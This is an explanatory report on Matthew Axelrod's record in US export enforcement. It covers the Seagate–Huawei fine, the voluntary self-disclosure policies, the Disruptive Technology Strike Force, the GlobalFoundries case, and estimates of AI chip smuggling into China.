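BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it extended the controls to some goods made outside the United States, under what it calls the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made product now needed a licence if the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was involved in the deal and the product came from a plant that was the direct product of certain American technology or software. A plant also qualified if a major component, such as an essential production machine, met that test. The foreign-made product did not have to contain any American parts.

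Only three companies could make the drives. Two of them publicly stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would continue and became Huawei's only supplier. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, which BIS counted as 429 violations. It also extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

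Seagate said it had believed at the time that it was complying with all relevant export laws (WorldECR, 2023). It appears to have reasoned that the rule did not cover drives made in its foreign factories because they were not the direct product of American equipment. The public announcement supports Seagate's account of what it believed, since companies do not usually advertise conduct they know is illegal. But Seagate should have doubted its reading of the rule when both competitors decided to stop. John Sonderman, who directed the Office of Export Enforcement under Axelrod, said companies had to examine their whole manufacturing process, including whether American technology had been used to build the essential tools.

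Seagate settled, so no court ruled on the question. The June 2022 policy had ended no-admission settlements, so Seagate had to admit the conduct that BIS described. But it did not have to admit bad faith, and it could still say publicly that it had thought the sales were legal.

BIS said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit from the sales. The legal maximum was twice the value of the drives, or about $2.2 billion, so Seagate paid about 14 percent of what BIS could have demanded. Under the old limit of $250,000 per violation for non-egregious cases, the base penalty would have been only about $107 million, so BIS probably treated at least some of the violations as egregious.

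Seagate could also pay its fine in instalments of $15 million a quarter over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. It accepted several years of audits and a suspended five-year denial order. The suspended order may have been the greater threat, since a ban on exporting would hurt a global manufacturer more than a fine spread over five years.

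### Objections from industry

Lawyers for exporters saw from the start that Axelrod meant to be tougher than his predecessors. One told Export Compliance Daily in 2022 that the new policies were a typical "new sheriff in town" move, though another thought the agency would benefit from fresh eyes. The April 2023 memo was harder for them to advise on because it penalised companies for not disclosing "significant" violations. Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023) noted that the memo did not define the word.

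In its September 2024 rule, BIS defined a significant violation as one that involves at least one aggravating factor, and said that a company that isn't sure should treat a violation as significant. The definition is less helpful than it could be because some aggravating factors, such as whether managers ignored warning signs, are matters of judgement. The new guidelines also gave BIS broader discretion to impose higher fines (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), so companies found it harder to predict what a disclosure would cost them.

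BIS can impose a heavier penalty for a violation if the company chose not to disclose it, so it is fair to question how voluntary disclosure is. In his January 2024 speech, Axelrod said that companies got "concrete benefits" for disclosing and should know that they risked "concrete costs" if they chose not to. Disclosure remains formally voluntary because failing to disclose is not usually a violation in itself.

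A company could also try to avoid the choice by not investigating, since it can't deliberately hide a violation it never found. Axelrod called this "self-blinding" and said it would not work, because BIS also considers the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. This is a weaker deterrent than the one for deliberate silence. A poor programme can raise the fine only if BIS discovers the violation, and a company that never looked for it has created less evidence.

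Some defence lawyers thought the policy would succeed. Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu argued in *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* that the changes made disclosing violations the better choice for companies. In 2026, however, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if the government becomes more aggressive about penalising those that come forward.

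### What survives in 2026

The Trump administration has kept much of this system. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* was still part of the federal regulations in August 2026. Writing the policies into regulations gave them only modest protection, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment. A later administration could repeal them as quickly as BIS adopted them.

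Recent settlements show that disclosure still earns a discount. BIS halved its penalty for the German manufacturer Bosch because the company had disclosed its violations and cooperated, but Bosch still paid $36 million for mistakes that were not wilful (Holland & Knight, 2026). Settlements also still include admissions. The engineering company Exyte disclosed its violations, admitted the conduct and paid $1.5 million, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. Because both companies came forward, neither case tested the extra penalty for deliberately not disclosing violations.

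Fines have become harsher since Axelrod left. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China. BIS said the amount reflected the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Seagate's sales were worth almost nine times as much, but its fine was only about a fifth larger. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported that David Peters, Axelrod's successor, has also called for higher maximum fines.

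Axelrod paired higher fines with training for companies and a programme that gave universities doing sensitive research a designated agent to contact. Government training and outreach have since slowed while penalties have risen, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

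## AI chip diversion, in office and in private practice

In October 2022, nine months into Axelrod's term, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China without a licence. The bureau defined the chips by fixed performance thresholds. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that the rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

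Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, could still sell China any chip that fell below the thresholds. One was the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, according to CSIS (2025). BIS restricted the H800 when it tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department restricted those too, in April 2025. Together they had as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s, a stronger Nvidia chip that China could not legally buy, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research institute Epoch AI. Axelrod could not stop these sales because they were legal, and a different part of BIS wrote the rules.

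The stronger chips reached China through smugglers. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu in the *New York Times* in August 2024, described an electronics market in Shenzhen where vendors were widely known to offer them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A business owner showed the reporters a message arranging an April 2024 delivery of $103 million in servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. China does not treat such sales as illegal, so American agents had to catch the chips before they arrived.

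### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

On 16 February 2023, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce departments to stop adversary states from acquiring sensitive US technology. Axelrod led it with Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to BIS. "Advances in technology have the potential to alter the world's balance of power," Axelrod said in the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*.

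The two men brought together BIS agents, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and prosecutors from fourteen US Attorneys' Offices, most of them in areas with high-tech industry. Their teams were to find cases by analysing data and intelligence, and to work with companies and foreign governments, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). The teams could prosecute smugglers or use BIS's civil penalties. In 2024 the two men added the Defense Department's criminal investigators and three more locations, in Texas, Georgia and North Carolina.

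In May 2023, Axelrod announced the Strike Force's first five enforcement actions. "Today, we're starting to see results," he said (*Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, 2023). He called the actions "just the beginning", JD Supra reported. By the end of 2024, the Strike Force had brought 26 criminal cases, 15 of them that year, according to *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of the office's 2024 work.

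Probably none of the 26 concerned smuggled AI chips. BIS's review lists cases about drone parts, firearms and a chipmaking machine sent to a Chinese company on the Entity List, but none about smuggled AI chips. The closest case was the arrest of a Chinese national for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The New York Law Journal's *In the 'Strike Zone'* surveyed at least twenty Strike Force cases in September 2025 and did not mention AI chips either. Neither source lists every case, but BIS would have had good reason to publicise a successful AI chip prosecution.

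Russia was the destination in more than half of the cases in that survey. Focusing on Russia was defensible while American components were turning up in Russian missiles, but it meant that the Strike Force, which Axelrod and Olsen had set up to protect advanced technology, spent much of its effort on ordinary electronics.

Gibson Dunn calls Axelrod "an architect" of the Strike Force. It continued after he left office, although Trump's Attorney General disbanded a similar task force on Russian sanctions in February 2025.

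### GlobalFoundries

On 1 November 2024 BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending 74 unlicensed shipments of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The wafers were lightly controlled, under much looser restrictions than AI chips.

GlobalFoundries made the wafers for another Chinese company, which asked GlobalFoundries to send them to SJ Semiconductor for testing and packaging. This was common practice and initially legal. In December 2020 the government put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List because of its ties to SMIC, a chipmaker that the United States linked to China's military industry.

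GlobalFoundries' software checked the recipient of every export against the government's lists. But before SJ Semiconductor was listed, somebody had entered the customer as the recipient instead, and SJ Semiconductor's name appeared only in the address field, so the software missed it, according to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024). For another customer that used SJ Semiconductor, GlobalFoundries had entered the name correctly, and the software blocked the shipments until BIS licensed them.

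Between February 2021 and October 2022 the company sent about 5,700 wafers worth $17.1 million without a licence. It reported the violations in April and November 2023. The April report came ten days before Axelrod's memo on penalising companies that do not report violations, so the memo cannot have prompted that report.

The maximum legal penalty for all 74 shipments was about $48.5 million, and GlobalFoundries paid roughly 1 percent of that. BIS (2024) attributed the reduction to the company's disclosure, cooperation and corrective measures. It probably also helped that the cause was a clerical error and that BIS had been willing to license shipments to the same recipient.

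Axelrod said in the announcement that "we want U.S. companies to be hypervigilant" when sending semiconductor materials to China. He said companies that fall short should disclose the violation, fix the problem and cooperate. The fine was small, but BIS seldom fines companies that voluntarily disclose violations. Troutman Pepper Locke found that the exceptions tend to involve high-priority national security matters.

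Axelrod's system worked in this case, where the company wanted to comply. His policies gave professional smugglers no comparable reason to come forward, since they get chips by lying to such companies.

### A small office and a growing trade

Researchers warned that Axelrod's office was not ready. CNAS wrote in June 2023 that BIS would "have to get more creative" to keep China from acquiring advanced computing power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that some smuggling was already under way and warned that it could grow. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) praised the October 2023 rule but asked BIS for an explicit export control strategy.

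Congress was also pressing BIS, though more about Russia. In September 2024, a Senate investigations subcommittee found that American technology was still getting into Russian weapons, often through Chinese smuggling networks (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

Axelrod himself said publicly in January 2024 that he was short of people. His staff of agents, analysts and compliance specialists grew from 170 in early 2022 to just over 200, by his law firm's count. That was modest growth for an office that took on the Russia and AI chip controls in the same year.

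He tried to make up for the shortage in other ways. He pushed companies to report themselves and each other, and in 2024 BIS automated its screening of the foreign parties named in licence applications. The screening could not catch smugglers, who do not apply for licences. BIS also put addresses on the Entity List for the first time, so that a smuggler could not escape the list by registering a new company at the same office. It listed 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey over shipments to Russia, not AI chips.

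Checks on foreign buyers were better suited to the problem. BIS completed more than 1,440 of them in 60 countries in 2024, or about four a day across all controlled goods. But these visits can fail too. Prosecutors say that after Axelrod left, smugglers who learned of a Commerce Department inspection filled a warehouse with dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial number stickers onto them.

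### How much got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. It combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the total for doubtful claims, and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell.

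The yearly figures, in H100 equivalents, separate Axelrod's last full year from the year after he left. Each group of researchers considered its range 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Earlier estimates | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), by CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), by ChinaTalk |

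By Epoch's central estimates, about a quarter of the smuggling happened in 2024 and nearly all the rest after Axelrod had left office. There is no comparable figure for 2022 and 2023, when the trade seems to have been small. Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their estimates for 2024 are not independent, but other evidence also suggests a large trade. In December 2024, researchers writing for CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale, although the researchers warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

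A large number of chips got past BIS in Axelrod's last year, and his office had no publicly known AI chip prosecution. His agents may still have known about some of the diversion, because export investigations often take years and several cases that became public after he left concern conduct from his time in office.

The oldest alleged scheme began in May 2023. Three people allegedly tried to buy hundreds of Nvidia servers for China through fake buyers in Thailand, starting with a $170 million order that October. The order fell through because of a company's own compliance checks, and so did a second one, according to Gerut. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a sham property company had sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025.

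A Texas case involves shipments from before and after Axelrod left office in January 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman, used a Houston shell company to buy 60 circuit boards carrying H100s from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the end user was American. In November 2024 a courier flew the boards to Singapore and then Hong Kong without trouble, according to The Wire China. Hsu tried again in February 2025, and BIS agents detained the chips in Atlanta.

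The smugglers then moved to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In May, BIS agents quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government account. Hsu pleaded guilty, and two other men have pleaded not guilty. Axelrod, who led the agents until January, can take some credit for them but not for the operation in May.

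The largest case is much harder to divide. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 and repacked them in unmarked boxes, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

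The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, and prosecutors did not break it down by year. They gave a date and value for only one batch of diverted servers, worth at least $510 million, which went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch assumed in its model that half of the chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model that the smugglers began diverting in April 2025. If so, no more than about half of the chips in the case could have gone to China while Axelrod was in office.

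The rise in 2025 also does not show that enforcement got worse after he left, because the ban on the H20 that April pushed Chinese buyers towards the black market. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in the following three months. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities have arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

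### At Gibson Dunn

Gibson Dunn announced on 27 February 2025, about a month after Axelrod left government, that he would co-chair a new sanctions and export enforcement practice with Adam Smith, who had worked at the Treasury's sanctions office. In Gibson Dunn's *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod* (2025), Axelrod predicted "increased scrutiny and risk" for companies and described the group as a "premier destination practice" for clients. The firm still listed him as a partner and co-chair in November 2026.

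He now defends companies against BIS, which he used to help run, and advises them on whether to report their own violations, under policies he wrote. His forecasts of tough enforcement therefore also promote his services. But he has been just as ready to say that BIS might not have the means to be tough, which is less useful for attracting clients.

In April 2025 he told Export Compliance Daily that BIS was "going to be aggressive" towards companies that broke its rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies That Violate* (2025). He was less sure the agency would have the resources, given funding cuts and staff turnover. Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Interviewed About the Ties Between the Bureau of Industry* (2025) reports that the next month he described a "tension" between officials' desire for aggressive enforcement and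 the administration's focus on cutting costs.

He was largely right about companies. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology that had gone illegally to China, by Gerut's count, more than half of it from Applied Materials. Smuggling investigations went less well. CBS News reported in December 2026 that dozens of Commerce Department inquiries into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025. According to the account quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others frustrated investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said. Some of those inquiries may have begun under Axelrod, but he had left before the alleged interference.

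Axelrod has criticised the administration more directly over its decision to take a share of companies' revenue in return for export licences. In September 2025 he called this "a sharp departure from what's happened in the past", according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod and Christopher Timura Discuss the Commerce Department's Use of Revenue-Sharing* (2025). He argued that either an export endangers national security or it doesn't, and that a payment to the government should not affect the answer. In office he likewise defended export controls as a matter of national security and human rights. The payment does not reduce the risk of an export, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve the sale, though a defender of the policy could reply that many exports carry some risk and some benefit, and that revenue counts as a benefit.

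By 2026 Congress had approved another $44 million for BIS to fight illegal technology exports. The administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls. The plans included new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. Axelrod told Global Investigations Review that "[m]ore agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions", according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026).

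That is likely true over several years, once new agents have learned the work and built cases. It would not have solved the problem CBS described, in which agents had cases they could not pursue. BIS has also lost experienced people since the start of 2025, and new agents will take time to replace them.

Later that April, Axelrod commented on a $1.7 million fine that BIS had suspended for a California maker of semiconductor tools. He explained that BIS sometimes sets a high fine to show that a violation was serious, even when it knows the company can't pay. Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Interviewed by Global Investigations Review About Suspension of Penalty* (2026) quotes him as saying that "BIS doesn't want companies to go out of business," but that enforcement also has a role in educating the public.
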